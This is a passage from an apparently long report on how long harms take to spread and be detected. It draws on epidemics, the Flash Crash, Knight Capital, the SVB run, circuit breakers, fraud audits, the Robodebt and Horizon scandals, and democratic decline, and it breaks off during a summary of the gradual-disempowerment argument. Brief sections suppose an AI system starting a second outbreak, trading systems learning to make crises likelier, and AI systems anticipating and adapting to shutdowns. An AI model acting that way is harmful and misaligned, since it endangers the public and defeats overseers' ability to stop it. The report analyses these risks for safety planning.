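| SARS | 2 to 4 in Hong Kong | Below 11% | At least 9 |
| Pandemic influenza | Below 21 | 30% to 50% | 2 to 3.3 |
| HIV | Above 1 and up to about 5 | Above 80% | At most 1.25 |

(The limit of 21 for influenza comes from an outbreak in a boarding school and is very loose.)

SARS, which spread to several countries in 2003 and killed at least 800 people, was easier to contain because patients carried the most virus five to ten days after they fell ill, which gave hospitals time to isolate them. If each case infects four other people on average (R₀ = 4) and 11% of transmission happens before or without symptoms (θ = 11%), isolating 90% of patients lowers the average number infected to about 0.8 and the outbreak shrinks, but isolating only 75% lowers it to about 1.3 and the outbreak still grows.

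Fraser and colleagues concluded that influenza would be very hard to control even if responders isolated 90% of patients and traced their contacts. People with influenza infect others early, and the illness lasts only days. HIV spreads much more slowly, which gave people decades to respond, but almost all transmission happens before AIDS develops, when there are no symptoms to prompt a response. Even if every AIDS patient had stopped infecting others and helped to trace contacts, this would have done little to control the early pandemic.

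COVID-19 was closer to influenza than to SARS in how much it spread without symptoms. *The implications of silent transmission for the control of COVID-19 outbreaks* attributes 48% of transmission to people who had yet to develop symptoms and 3.4% to people who never did, if 17.9% of infections are asymptomatic. Together these give a θ of about 51%, so isolation could control the disease only if R₀ were below about 1.9. *Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics* (Gopal, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2023) gives an R₀ of about 2.8 for the original virus. In the silent transmission study's model, more than a quarter of the population still caught the virus when every patient with symptoms isolated immediately.

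A slow response also makes this condition harder to meet, because Fraser and colleagues count infections between the first symptoms and isolation as part of θ. During the SARS outbreak in Hong Kong, patients continued to reach hospital two days or more after falling ill. If R₀ is 3 and θ is 11% when every patient is isolated at the first symptoms, immediate isolation would reduce R to 0.33, but if delays raised θ to 40%, R would be 1.2 and the outbreak would continue to grow.

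Researchers can estimate θ by tracing the contacts of early patients, but it changes during an outbreak. *Time from Symptom Onset to Hospitalisation of Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19) Cases* shows that when hospitals isolate sick people faster, people with few symptoms account for a larger share of the remaining transmission. A high θ late in an outbreak may therefore be a sign that isolation is working. Early in an outbreak, not knowing θ makes forecasting much harder. According to *Detecting Presymptomatic Infection Is Necessary to Forecast Major Epidemics*, forecasters need data on infections that have not yet caused symptoms to predict precisely whether a major epidemic will follow, even if doctors count the sick accurately.

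### Visible and silent pandemics

Gopal and colleagues describe two ways in which a pandemic could cause societies to collapse. In a "Wildfire" pandemic, a highly lethal disease spreads quickly and visibly. Supplies of food, water and power fail because too many essential workers die, fall ill or stay home out of fear. In a "Stealth" pandemic, an infection with few or no early symptoms spreads to most people, then causes severe harm years later.

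People would notice a Wildfire pandemic without special sequencing, although a delay of even days still matters. Many responses take longer than the disease takes to spread. The Omicron variant of COVID-19 infected about a quarter of North Americans and half of Europeans within 100 days of its sequencing in Africa. The US government's goal is to make vaccines widely available within 130 days of sequencing a new pathogen, so even a vaccine that met the goal would have come too late for many people. Gopal and colleagues therefore want countries to stockpile protective equipment for essential workers in advance. This resembles the rule in nuclear plants that safety systems must work without operators for the first 30 minutes.

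In a Stealth pandemic, doctors would have no unusual patients to report, and laboratories rarely sequence samples from people with common colds, so Gopal and colleagues expect that it would almost certainly go unnoticed today. They consider deep metagenomic sequencing a reliable way to detect one, but there is no actual case to test this on.

Once the infection was detected, experts would still have to convince officials that it justified expensive restrictions, even though it seemed harmless and had caused no hospitalisations or deaths. Gopal and colleagues think elected politicians would be among the least likely to act, and recommend briefing military, medical and religious leaders beforehand so that a warning does not come as a complete surprise. Medical examinations could then show whether the infection was having the predicted effects.

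The time available depends on whether people are trying to prevent infections or treat them. If a silent infection doubles every 4.1 days, it spreads from 1% of a population to about half in less than four weeks. Raising the alarm at 0.01% instead of 1% would add 27 days. Either way, that is very little time to persuade a sceptical public. But researchers looking for a treatment would have at least a year before the delayed effects appeared, so an alarm at 1% would still be valuable to them.

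A safety guarantee with a 30-day horizon would cover almost none of the spread or illness. In 30 days, a silent infection that starts with one person grows to only about 160 cases, with no one seriously ill yet.

### If an AI system contributed to an outbreak

Most of this record would still apply if an AI system had contributed to an outbreak. Once people infect each other, the doubling time, the timing of symptoms and laboratory delays do not depend on how the outbreak started. Responders can also isolate patients and trace contacts without knowing the original cause. Premise 3, that someone identifies the cause, therefore matters less for stopping an epidemic than for stopping the antibiotic orders in the city.

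Knowing the cause still matters for preventing another outbreak. Pekar and colleagues could date the first infection in Hubei to within a few weeks but could not establish how it happened. If an AI system caused an outbreak and was still operating, it could start a second one while health workers were busy with the first.

The slow start of COVID-19 is a less reliable guide because it depended partly on the virus beginning with one person in one place. Most outbreaks that begin this way die out by chance. Gopal and colleagues warn that a deliberate release could begin in several places at once and leave less time to respond. Analysts of AI misuse therefore can't assume that the world would again have two months before the thousandth infection.

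The 7-1-7 results also come mostly from diseases that doctors know and laboratories can test for. Officials named a new or unexpected pathogen in only three of the 129 obstacles that Bochner and colleagues collected. Responders can miss the target and still contain an outbreak, so the results are not failure rates. But responders were on time in 27% of events in one study and 50% in the other, so a safety analysis that relies on a response within 15 days can hardly claim that they will be on time in 90% of cases.

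For a slow harm such as antibiotic resistance, the target could even hide the delay. If officials measured from the point when resistance reached the laboratories' alarm level, they would record a detection delay of zero instead of eight months. The planner's control over reagents would also affect laboratory confirmation, which was already the most common obstacle across detection, notification and response combined.

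## Financial contagion, supervisors and audits

Some financial failures run their whole course within an hour, whereas COVID-19 took about two months to infect its first thousand people. Exchanges record the time of every trade, so investigators can follow these failures second by second. Other financial harms, such as fraud or a bank's bad bet on interest rates, build up for years. Finance therefore offers evidence about both harms that are too fast for people to stop and harms slow enough that supervisors and auditors should have plenty of time to catch them.

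### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, US share prices were already falling because of worries about Greece. The Dow Jones index had lost about 1.5% by 2 p.m., as the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share markets, testified the following week. Half an hour later, a large investor began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-Mini is a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. The CFTC and SEC's *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, which the SEC's staff wrote with the regulator of futures markets, gives this sequence:

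1. From 2:32 p.m., the investor's program sold contracts at 9% of the trading volume of the previous minute, whatever the price.
2. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers trade many times a second, bought many of these contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other. This raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster.
3. Between 2:41 and 2:45:27, the price fell by more than 5%. In the last 14 seconds, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold.
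4. At 2:45:28, the exchange's computers paused trading for five seconds.
5. When trading resumed, the price stabilised, and it soon began to recover.

The exchange had designed this pause to deal with stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once the price falls to a chosen level. Those sales can push the price down far enough to trigger more stop-loss orders. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange executed none (Institute for Financial Markets, 2011). This gave buyers time to return before the next sale.

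One event cannot prove that the pause caused the recovery, but the investor's program kept selling for several minutes while prices rose, so the recovery did not depend on the seller stopping. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that a joint advisory committee to the two regulators thought the pause had worked well but warned that five seconds might be too short after a major news event.

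The pause covered only the futures. More than 20,000 share trades took place at prices at least 60% above or below those of a few minutes earlier, some at a penny and others at $100,000. Most prices were back to normal by 3 p.m., and the exchanges later cancelled the extreme trades.

The exchange's computers could interrupt the fall without an explanation of the crash, which took far longer to produce. Regulators published their findings almost five months after the crash, and in 2015 US prosecutors charged a London trader with contributing to it by placing orders he meant to cancel.

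### Knight Capital

Employees at Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of US share trading, tried to find the explanation first. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what happened. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

Knight's router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In 2003, Knight stopped using one of the router's functions but left the code in place. Two years later, its programmers moved the counter that stopped this function once it had filled an order, and nobody tested the function again. In July 2012, Knight installed new code that reused the old function's switch, but a technician failed to install it on one of the eight servers. When the market opened on 1 August, that server ran the old function, which filled the same customer orders again and again.

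In 45 minutes, Knight's router turned 212 customer orders into four million trades. The firm ended up with unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion and lost more than $460 million. The defect had been dormant for seven years, then did all its harm too quickly for most people to have met to discuss it.

The main problem was acting on signs of the error, not detecting them. Knight's systems had sent employees 97 e-mails mentioning the error before the market opened, the first about an hour and a half earlier, but these were not designed as alerts and staff generally did not read them. Senior employees noticed large positions building up as soon as trading began. The account that held these positions had a $2 million limit, which Knight's positions would have passed in less than a second if they grew at an even rate. But the monitoring software did not display the limit, gave no automatic alert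 and could not stop new orders.

While the technology team looked for the cause, the router stayed connected to the market. The team removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked correctly, which activated the old function on those servers too and made the problem worse. The SEC concluded that Knight had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. One of Knight's trading groups already had software that stopped certain strategies when their losses passed a limit, but the router had nothing similar.

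Knight also had a warning the year before, in October 2011, when a trading desk accidentally used test data to set its prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system so the same mistake could not easily recur, but did not ask whether other systems could also send mistaken orders. Engineers, by contrast, improved bridges by learning general lessons from the ones that fell.

### How losses spread

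Knight's trades moved the share prices of 37 companies by more than 10%, but Knight bore the $460 million loss itself. In a wider crisis, one firm's losses cause losses at others.

Forced sales are one way financial contagion spreads. Suppose a fund owns shares worth $100 million and has borrowed $90 million to buy them, and its lenders require that its assets be no more than ten times its own money. If share prices fall by 2%, the fund's shares are worth $98 million and its own money shrinks from $10 million to $8 million. It can then hold at most $80 million of shares, so it has to sell $18 million worth, which can push prices down further and force other funds to sell.

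If each 1% fall leads to forced sales that lower prices by a further k%, the total fall, in percent, is

1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k)

as long as k is less than 1. With k = 0.5 the fall doubles, and with k = 0.9 it becomes ten times as large. At 1 or above, it continues until new buyers arrive or trading stops. The number k plays the same part as the reproduction number in an epidemic, and it rises when many firms have borrowed heavily to buy the same assets.

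A bank run can happen even when nobody is mistaken about the bank. Suppose a bank owes its depositors $100 million and owns bonds that will pay $100 million in a few years but would sell for only $80 million today. If all the depositors wait, the bank can pay them in full. If they withdraw $40 million now, the bank has to sell half its bonds, and the other half will pay only $50 million of the $60 million it still owes. Anyone who expects others to withdraw therefore has a reason to withdraw too. Deposit insurance removes this reason, but in the United States it normally covers only $250,000 per depositor at each bank.

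Banks also lend to each other, which Prasanna Gai and Sujit Kapadia modelled in *Contagion in financial networks* (2010). In their main example, each bank has capital (its own money, which absorbs losses) equal to 4% of its assets, and has lent 20% of its assets to other banks in equal shares. If a bank has ten borrowers and one fails and pays nothing back, the bank loses 2% of its assets and survives. If three fail, it loses 6% and fails too, passing losses on to its own lenders.

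More links between banks make it easier to absorb one failure but also give a large shock more routes to spread. Gai and Kapadia found that contagion in well-connected networks was rare but could bring down nearly every bank when it occurred. Shocks that look the same beforehand can have very different results, depending on where they strike. A regulator who has seen the banking system absorb many failures therefore has only weak evidence that it will absorb the next one.

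### The run on Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), a Californian bank for technology companies and their investors, was unusually exposed to a run. Its assets tripled between 2019 and 2021. Most of its deposits were above the insurance limit, and it had put much of the money into long-term securities that lost value when interest rates rose in 2022.

On 8 March 2023, SVB announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at a loss and needed new capital. The next day, depositors tried to withdraw $42 billion, according to a regulatory filing reported in *$42 billion in one day* (Weinstein, 2023). The bank's managers expected depositors to withdraw another $100 billion on 10 March. Together, the two days' withdrawals would have totalled about 85% of all deposits, according to the *Executive Summary* of the Federal Reserve's review. California's banking regulator closed SVB on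 10 March.

Earlier bank runs were much slower. In 2008, Washington Mutual lost $19 billion in deposits over 16 days and Wachovia lost about $10 billion over eight, a little over $1 billion a day at each bank. SVB lost deposits more than 30 times as fast, partly because its depositors belonged to a small network of investors and companies that shared their worries on social media.

Once the run began, hardly any time was left to save the bank. Supervisors had much longer to act while its weaknesses were building up, and they knew about many of them.

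| Date | What supervisors found or did |
|---|---|
| 2018 to 2020 | Told SVB about weaknesses in its risk management, but rated its management satisfactory |
| 2020, 2021 and 2022 | Noted problems with interest rate risk in three yearly examinations, without making them formal findings |
| 2 November 2021 | Issued six formal findings about liquidity, the bank's ability to pay out cash when depositors ask for it |
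| 31 May 2022 | Issued three findings about the board, risk management and internal audit, all requiring immediate attention |
| 17 August 2022 | Downgraded SVB for the first time since at least 2017 |
| 15 November 2022 | Issued a formal finding about interest rate risk |
| 10 March 2023 | SVB failed with 31 findings still open |

SVB failed sixteen months after the liquidity findings. For more than seven months toward the end of that period, supervisors were preparing an informal enforcement agreement, which they had not delivered when the bank failed. In the letter accompanying its review, the Federal Reserve (2023) admitted that SVB's supervisors "failed to take forceful enough action".

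### Why supervisors did not compel a remedy

Supervisors hesitated partly because the harm had not happened yet. The bank was profitable, and the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* explains that supervisors treated its good results and lack of losses as reasons to worry less about its risk management. (SVBFG was the bank's parent company.) A new team took over in 2021 and found serious problems within months, but it was reluctant to downgrade a bank its predecessors had just called satisfactory. It got permission to postpone the rating and gathered more evidence.

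Supervisors also needed other people's agreement. The staff responsible for SVB at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco usually sought consensus with the Federal Reserve Board in Washington before changing a rating, and they needed approval from the Board's staff to take enforcement action against a bank of that size. In interviews for the review, supervisors described pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof, though the Federal Reserve points out that no formal policy required either. In 2021, staff told SVB to expect an enforcement agreement about its information technology, then dropped the matter because they thought policymakers would not pursue it.

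The number of Federal Reserve supervisors fell by 3% between 2016 and 2022, while banking assets grew by 37%. The pandemic also led to cancelled examinations just when Silicon Valley Bank was growing fastest.

Supervisors missed some risks at Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) and failed to act on others. They underestimated how quickly large depositors could leave, and did not consider interest rates a material risk to the bank until late 2022. But they knew that from July 2022, SVB repeatedly failed its own test of whether it could pay depositors in a crisis. This broke a regulation and should have led, without further debate, to an order for immediate action, but supervisors accepted the bank's description of the shortfall as "operational".

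The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* also blame looser rules for medium-sized banks after 2018, but say stricter rules might not have saved SVB. American Action Forum, a think tank, disputes this explanation and points to inflation and the Federal Reserve's own interest rate rises. The dates in the table are the same under either explanation.

Officials acted much faster after the failure, when everyone could see the harm. On 12 March, they protected all deposits at SVB and at Signature Bank, which had also failed, and the Federal Reserve created a programme offering other banks loans of up to a year. The programme had about $74 billion in loans outstanding by 19 April, according to GAO (2023), the US Congress's audit office. The Federal Reserve, which could not finish an enforcement agreement in seven months, set up this emergency programme in about two days, using powers it already had.

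### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker is a rule that stops trading when prices move by a set amount. Officials and exchanges debate the rule beforehand, so nobody has to decide on the day whether to stop trading. US exchanges have had market-wide circuit breakers since the crash of 1987, and the current ones date from 2013.

| Fall in the S&P 500 since the previous day's close | Trading halt |
|---|---|
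| 7% | 15 minutes |
| 13% | 15 minutes |
| 20% | Rest of the day |

The first two levels do not stop trading after 3:25 p.m. Individual shares have their own limits. A month after the Flash Crash, the SEC approved a five-minute halt for any share whose price moved by 10% within five minutes, as CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) describes. The rule at first covered only S&P 500 companies, and regulators later extended it to other shares. If it had covered every share on 6 May, it might have prevented many of the trades at a penny.

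In March 2020, as COVID-19 spread, the market-wide breakers stopped trading four times, each time at the 7% level.

| Date | Start of the halt | S&P 500 at the end of the day |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m. | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | −5.2% |

On three of these days, the index closed below the level at which trading had stopped. In the Flash Crash, much of the harm came from the trading itself, so a pause could help end it. In March 2020, investors were also reacting to a pandemic, which continued during the halts. Such a halt can still give traders time to raise cash and check their information, but it cannot remove the reason for selling.

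Critics object that a circuit breaker can cause the fall it is meant to interrupt. If the market is down 6% and trading will stop at 7%, anyone who needs to sell that day has a reason to sell immediately, and those sales push the market towards 7%. Economists call this the magnet effect. The best-known example is from China in January 2016, where new rules stopped trading for 15 minutes after a fall of 5% and for the rest of the day after 7%. The market reached both levels on 4 January and again on 7 January, when trading stopped for the day about a minute after the first halt ended. Regulators suspended the rules that evening.

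Chinese shares had other reasons to fall that week, including a weakening currency, so we can't tell from this case how much of the selling the rules caused. In 2021, a group of US exchanges and trading firms reviewed the American halts and concluded that they had calmed the market without causing harm. But the group had only four halts to study, and its members had helped design and run the system. The wider gap between the American thresholds may also matter, since after the halt at 7% the market has to fall another six percentage points before trading stops again.

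Exchanges can set a sensitive threshold for circuit breakers because a false alarm stops trading for only 15 minutes. Stopping a hospital's medicine orders for 15 minutes would also be harmless, but responding to the resistant bacteria in the city would require a change lasting months, and a false alarm would then deprive patients of useful drugs.

### Audits and the length of frauds

Company frauds usually leave more time to detect and correct them than a market crash does, but only if someone looks. If an auditor visits once a year, a new fraud stays hidden for six months on average, even if the auditor is perfect, and for almost a year if it begins the day after a visit.

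Most audits also miss some frauds. If visits are T months apart and each has a probability p of finding the fraud, the average detection delay is

T × (1/p − ½)

The probability p depends partly on how many records the auditor checks. Suppose one payment in 1,000 is false, and the auditor checks a random sample of recent payments and recognises every false one in it.

| Audit | Chance that one visit finds the fraud | Average detection delay |
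|---|---|---|
| Yearly, 100 payments | 10% | 10 years |
| Yearly, 1,000 payments | 63% | 13 months |
| Quarterly, 250 payments each time | 22% | 12 months |
| Yearly, all payments | 100% | 6 months |
| Quarterly, all payments | 100% | 6 weeks |

Spreading the same 1,000 checks a year over quarterly visits shortens the delay in detection by only about a month. More frequent audits help much more when each one is thorough. In practice the delay will be longer, because a careful thief makes false payments look genuine.

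The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, a professional body, surveys its members every two years about frauds that people committed against their own employers. Its latest report, *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), covers 2,402 cases in 143 countries, according to the announcement in Folsom Local News' *84% of fraudsters show at least one behavioral red flag* (2026). The median fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it, the same as in the 2024 edition.

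A third of the frauds lasted less than six months and 5% lasted more than five years. According to Porte Brown's *New Report Sheds Light on Recent Fraud Trends*, the median loss was $40,000 for frauds caught within six months and $1.12 million for those that lasted over five years. Senior managers probably account for part of this 28-fold difference, since they can steal more each month and hide it better. These figures include only frauds that somebody found and investigated, so the true median duration could be well above 12 months.

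Auditors find relatively few frauds. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds in the 2026 survey, and more than half of those tips came from employees, Accounting Today reports. Tips had the same share in ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2024* (2024), where internal audits uncovered 14% of frauds and external audits only 3%. Audits may still deter people from stealing, and a tip often arrives before the next audit could find anything. But these numbers give little support to a safety plan that relies on yearly audits to catch hidden harm.

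Watching employees' behaviour for signs of fraud is less promising than it sounds. In the 2026 survey, 84% of fraudsters had shown at least one warning sign, such as refusing to take holidays. But many honest employees also skip holidays, and the survey covers only fraud cases, so it can't be used to calculate a false alarm rate.

Tips depend on colleagues who see the work, understand it and are willing to report what looks wrong. When the medicine planner replaces the staff who ordered drugs by hand, the city loses many of the people who could have noticed a strange order. Even if the city hires more auditors, it could detect problems later than before.

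### Whether AI makes crises faster

Banks and regulators expect AI to affect how fast crises unfold and how similarly firms behave. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that firms using similar models or data could take similar positions and react in the same way under stress, amplifying shocks. It also said trading systems might learn to profit from crises and act to make them more likely. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial authorities internationally, focused in October 2025 on firms' dependence on a few AI suppliers and found that many authorities were only beginning to monitor it.

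Banks that use similar models are more likely to all sell at once. Suppose ten banks each have a 10% chance of selling on a given day. If they decide independently, all ten sell on about one day in ten billion. If they all follow the same model, they all sell on one day in ten. The average number of sellers is the same in both cases, so a supervisor who examined each bank separately would see no difference.

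In *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (2024, revised 2025), Danielsson and Uthemann use a game-theoretic model, a mathematical account of decisions that depend on what others are expected to do. They find that AI makes crises faster and more severe because it processes information sooner, draws on common data and responds to what other firms' systems are likely to do. In a bank run, for example, each depositor's best choice depends on what the others do. If AI systems can work out within minutes that others will withdraw their money, waiting becomes more dangerous for everyone.

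Their earlier VoxEU column, *AI financial crises*, estimates that stress which once took days or weeks to unfold could now take minutes or hours. It also says that AI could stabilise markets, depending on how severe the shock is and what objectives firms give their systems. For example, a system that correctly predicts a small fall will be temporary may buy while frightened people sell.

Very little of this rests on data about AI in a crisis. The Bank of England and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority surveyed financial firms in 2024 and found that 75% used AI, but that only 2% of the uses involved fully autonomous decisions. The survey did not measure how AI would affect a crash. Data from the Flash Crash and Knight Capital show how fast automated trading can multiply an error, but the programs involved followed fixed rules. Those cases leave open whether systems that learn will choose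 the same trades. *Artificial Intelligence* (Danielsson, 2026), a set of teaching slides from August, still lists correlated positions and the speed of markets under stress as concerns.

Danielsson also doubts that an off switch like a circuit breaker would work on AI. In *AI and financial stability* (Danielsson, 2025), he points out that financial firms may depend on their AI systems to function, so turning them off could be more disruptive than leaving them on. The systems may also anticipate a shutdown and adapt to it, as human traders can when a halt approaches. He and Uthemann instead propose emergency lending that starts automatically. That would address the delay between recognising a crisis and deciding to act, but a central bank would have to set the conditions for lending before it knew what the next crisis looked like.

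## Slow institutional decay

In institutional decay, an institution loses its ability to do its job, or people lose their ability to correct it, while its outward forms remain. The offices stay open, officials publish the yearly report, and people can still file complaints. This can happen without a failure that everyone can see, like that of Silicon Valley Bank, whose supervisors recorded most of its weaknesses but acted too late.

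Suppose health inspectors visit each of a city's 20 hospitals once a year and find 60 faults in total. A budget cut then shortens each visit from two days to half a day. The inspectors still write 20 reports a year, but now they find only 20 faults. The number they find is the number of faults present multiplied by the share they notice, so someone who sees only the reports can't tell whether the hospitals have become much safer or the inspectors are noticing a much smaller share of the faults.

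Decay also has no clear beginning, unlike the COVID-19 epidemic, for which researchers could estimate when the first person in Hubei was infected. An inspector skipping a ward, a judge taking an official's word for something, and an experienced clerk retiring each have an innocent explanation. A CUSUM chart would need an agreed normal level, which doesn't exist for the health of an institution. People's sense of what is normal also shifts, as it does with the weather. Even a fall in complaints is ambiguous, because people stop complaining when they are satisfied or when they have given up.

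### Robodebt, the childcare benefits scandal and Horizon

Three scandals over official computer systems show how long an institution can go on harming people who are already complaining.

Australia's Robodebt scheme was meant to identify people who had been overpaid welfare benefits. It used income averaging, which spread a person's yearly income from tax records evenly over the year. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months of work and claimed benefits for the other six would seem to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, and could receive a demand for money they did not owe. According to Mortgage Business, the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019. The government recovered over A$750 million of this from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). The official inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt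 Scheme, found that the scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, almost three years before it ended.

The Dutch tax authority pays parents an allowance towards childcare. When officials suspected fraud at a childcare organisation, they stopped all its customers' allowances at once and then looked for mistakes. A single unpaid contribution could reduce a family's allowance to zero, and the family then had to repay everything it had received. Parents accused of malice or gross negligence had to repay within 24 months and could lose their cars or homes.

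*Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of a Dutch House of Representatives inquiry, found that ministers had received warnings since 2013. In August of that year, officials at the social affairs ministry reported that full repayment of childcare benefits was a very severe penalty for parents who had believed advertisements for free childcare. In December, the minister received letters from victims. In August 2017, the National Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, reported on the cases of 232 families. The demands for full repayment ended in October 2019, when the highest administrative court stopped accepting them.

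Britain's Post Office used accounting software called Horizon, supplied by Fujitsu. Self-employed sub-postmasters ran most branches, and when Horizon showed that money was missing, the Post Office demanded it from them. It prosecuted about 1,000 of them between 1999 and 2015, according to IBTimes UK's *Post Office Horizon Scandal*. Errors in the software had created many of the shortfalls. Alan Bates, who ran a branch in Wales, reported an unexplained shortfall in 2000 and later led the group that sued the Post Office. In December 2019, the High Court found that Horizon's errors had caused shortfalls in branch accounts.

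| | Robodebt | Childcare benefits | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early complaints | Heavy public criticism by the end of 2016 | Victims' letters to a minister, December 2013 | 2000 |
| Official recognition | Court ruling, 2019 | Ombudsman's report, August 2017 | High Court judgment, December 2019 |
| End of the practice | November 2019 | October 2019 | Last prosecutions in 2015 |
| Time from complaints to end | Nearly 3 years | Nearly 6 years | About 15 years |
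| Redress | A$1.2 billion settlement, 2020 | Promised in 2020, with many families still waiting in 2024 | Over 10,000 people seeking it in 2025 |

The delay was probably longer than the first two columns show, since people must have complained to the offices that sent the demands before the public or a minister heard of the problem. The three cases can't show how often institutions fail like this, because they are well known for having ended in public inquiries. Other failures may have ended within weeks or never come to light.

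### Why officials did not believe the victims

The victims noticed the harm quickly because they received demands for thousands of pounds. Most of the delay came afterwards, while officials refused to believe them or put off a decision.

Each sub-postmaster could see only one branch's accounts. Many later testified that the Post Office's helpline had told them nobody else had the problem. English courts presumed a computer was working properly unless there was evidence against it, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held most of that evidence. Sir Wyn Williams, the retired judge who chairs the public inquiry, concluded that a number of senior people at the Post Office knew the original version of Horizon could make errors, The Independent reports.

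Dutch ministers received figures on the results of the fraud campaign but said they were not told about its methods. The tax authority had received €25 million for extra checks on condition that it recoup the money every year by paying out fewer incorrect allowances. An allowance that officials stopped by mistake would also have looked like a saving. The responsible state secretary, Menno Snel, took the 232 families in the Ombudsman's report to be an isolated case and began to doubt this only in March 2019, 19 months after the report.

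The Australian Royal Commission concluded that if the minister Christian Porter had promptly asked for advice on the scheme's legal basis in early 2017, his department would probably have found it unlawful and ended it, The New Daily reports. That would have stopped the scheme more than two years sooner.

The Dutch parents formally had several safeguards, including an objections procedure, the courts, ministers and parliament, but these failed together. The tax authority had asked the courts to confirm its strict approach, the courts did so for years, and officials then cited those rulings as a reason to change nothing.

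Redress was also slow. DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024) describes parents who were still trying to get their children back from foster care. In June 2026, NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* reported, citing a Dutch newspaper's sources, that the finance ministry had also compensated at least 20,000 parents who were not really victims. By the time officials acknowledged the injustice, they could no longer reliably identify its victims.

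Some of the harm had become irreversible years before the courts ruled. The Daily Aus' *'Crude and cruel'* reports that the Robodebt inquiry identified at least three suicides that appeared to result from debt notices. Scottish Legal News' *At least 13 suicides linked to Post Office Horizon scandal* reports Williams' finding that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the Horizon scandal.

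None of these systems was modern AI. Horizon kept accounts, and Robodebt applied a simple averaging rule. The Dutch tax authority did use a self-learning model to choose which applications to check, and the Dutch data protection authority found its use of nationality discriminatory. But the harsh repayments came from the law and from officials' interpretation of it. The cases are therefore evidence about how institutions respond when people say a computer-based process is harming them, and only weak evidence about how AI systems will behave.

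### The dispute over democratic decline

The three practices ended because judges, an ombudsman, journalists and members of parliament could still challenge the officials responsible. Political scientists disagree about whether such checks are weakening around the world.

Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project based at the University of Gothenburg, has over 4,200 experts rate elections, civil liberties and checks on government in their areas of expertise. It combines their ratings into a democracy score from 0 to 1. In *Democracy Report 2026*, Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026) found that every average score they calculated had declined, though the size of the decline depends on how much weight each country gets.

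| Weight of each country | Peak of the average score | Fall from the peak to 2025 | When the average was last this low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.41 in 2012 | 10% | 1995 |
| By population | 0.39 in 2003 | 30% | 1978 |
| By size of economy | 0.60 in 2000 | More than 36% | Over 50 years ago |

By one count, 44 countries are becoming more autocratic, compared with 12 in 2005. The average democracy score, with each country weighted equally, peaked in 2012, but its fall has been statistically significant only since 2020. Even with thousands of experts and data going back to 1789, it took eight years before the decline could be distinguished from uncertainty in the scores.

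Little and Meng (2024), in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, doubt that the world as a whole had become less democratic. They looked at indicators that require little judgement, such as whether the ruling party lost an election, and found them mostly stable up to about 2020. Ruling parties kept losing elections about as often as they had since the late 1990s. Between 2000 and 2018, leaders who had reached a term limit tried to evade it in 60 of 234 cases and succeeded in 34, with no clear trend. More journalists went to prison, but fewer were murdered.

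Little and Meng suggest that the experts' standards may have shifted, perhaps because news coverage of democratic decline made them more pessimistic. In their model, the change in the average score is

change in score = real change in democracy + change in the experts' shared bias

Asking more experts averages out their individual errors but does not remove any bias they share. V-Dem corrects for experts who are always harsher or more lenient than others, but the correction assumes that each expert's standards stay the same over time.

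V-Dem researchers tested this explanation in *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions* (Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues, 2025) by surveying 334 of their own experts, about a fifth of those active in 2024. Half, chosen at random, answered a question about global democracy before rating the trend in their own country, and the other half answered the questions in the opposite order. On a scale from 0 (substantial decline) to 1 (substantial improvement), the first group rated their own country 0.31 on average and the second group 0.35, a difference that was not statistically significant. Thinking about global democracy first did, however, lead the experts to rate restaurants in their country slightly lower, at 0.63 instead of 0.71.

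This is some evidence against Little and Meng's explanation, but one survey question is a much weaker influence than years of worrying news, and both groups had already read that news. Given the uncertainty, the real effect could also be as large as 0.11. Marquardt and colleagues add that objective indicators can have their own errors and biases.

The dispute is hard to settle because decay leaves institutions' outward forms in place, and those forms are the easiest to measure objectively. Nord and colleagues report that V-Dem's score for the US Congress's constraints on the president fell by a third in 2025, while the quality of elections held steady. An index of election results and written rules would show almost none of that change. Little and Meng accept that leaders may be turning to subtler methods, but they consider it an extraordinary claim that the world is declining only in ways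 that need an expert's judgement to detect, and they want stronger evidence for it. That demand is reasonable in research, but officials who wait for experts to agree before acting may lose many years of the correction window.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that AI could cause institutional decay everywhere at once, even if no AI system ever seeks power or disobeys its users. Their argument has six steps:

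1. Economies, states and cultures mostly produce results that people want, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People influence them in two ways. They vote and choose what to buy, and they also supply labour and thought that institutions need in order to function.
3. If AI replaces that labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where institutions already gain from harming people, AI may help them pursue those gains more effectively.
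5. Problems in one area spread to others. For example, companies can use their wealth to change the law, and the new law can make them wealthier.
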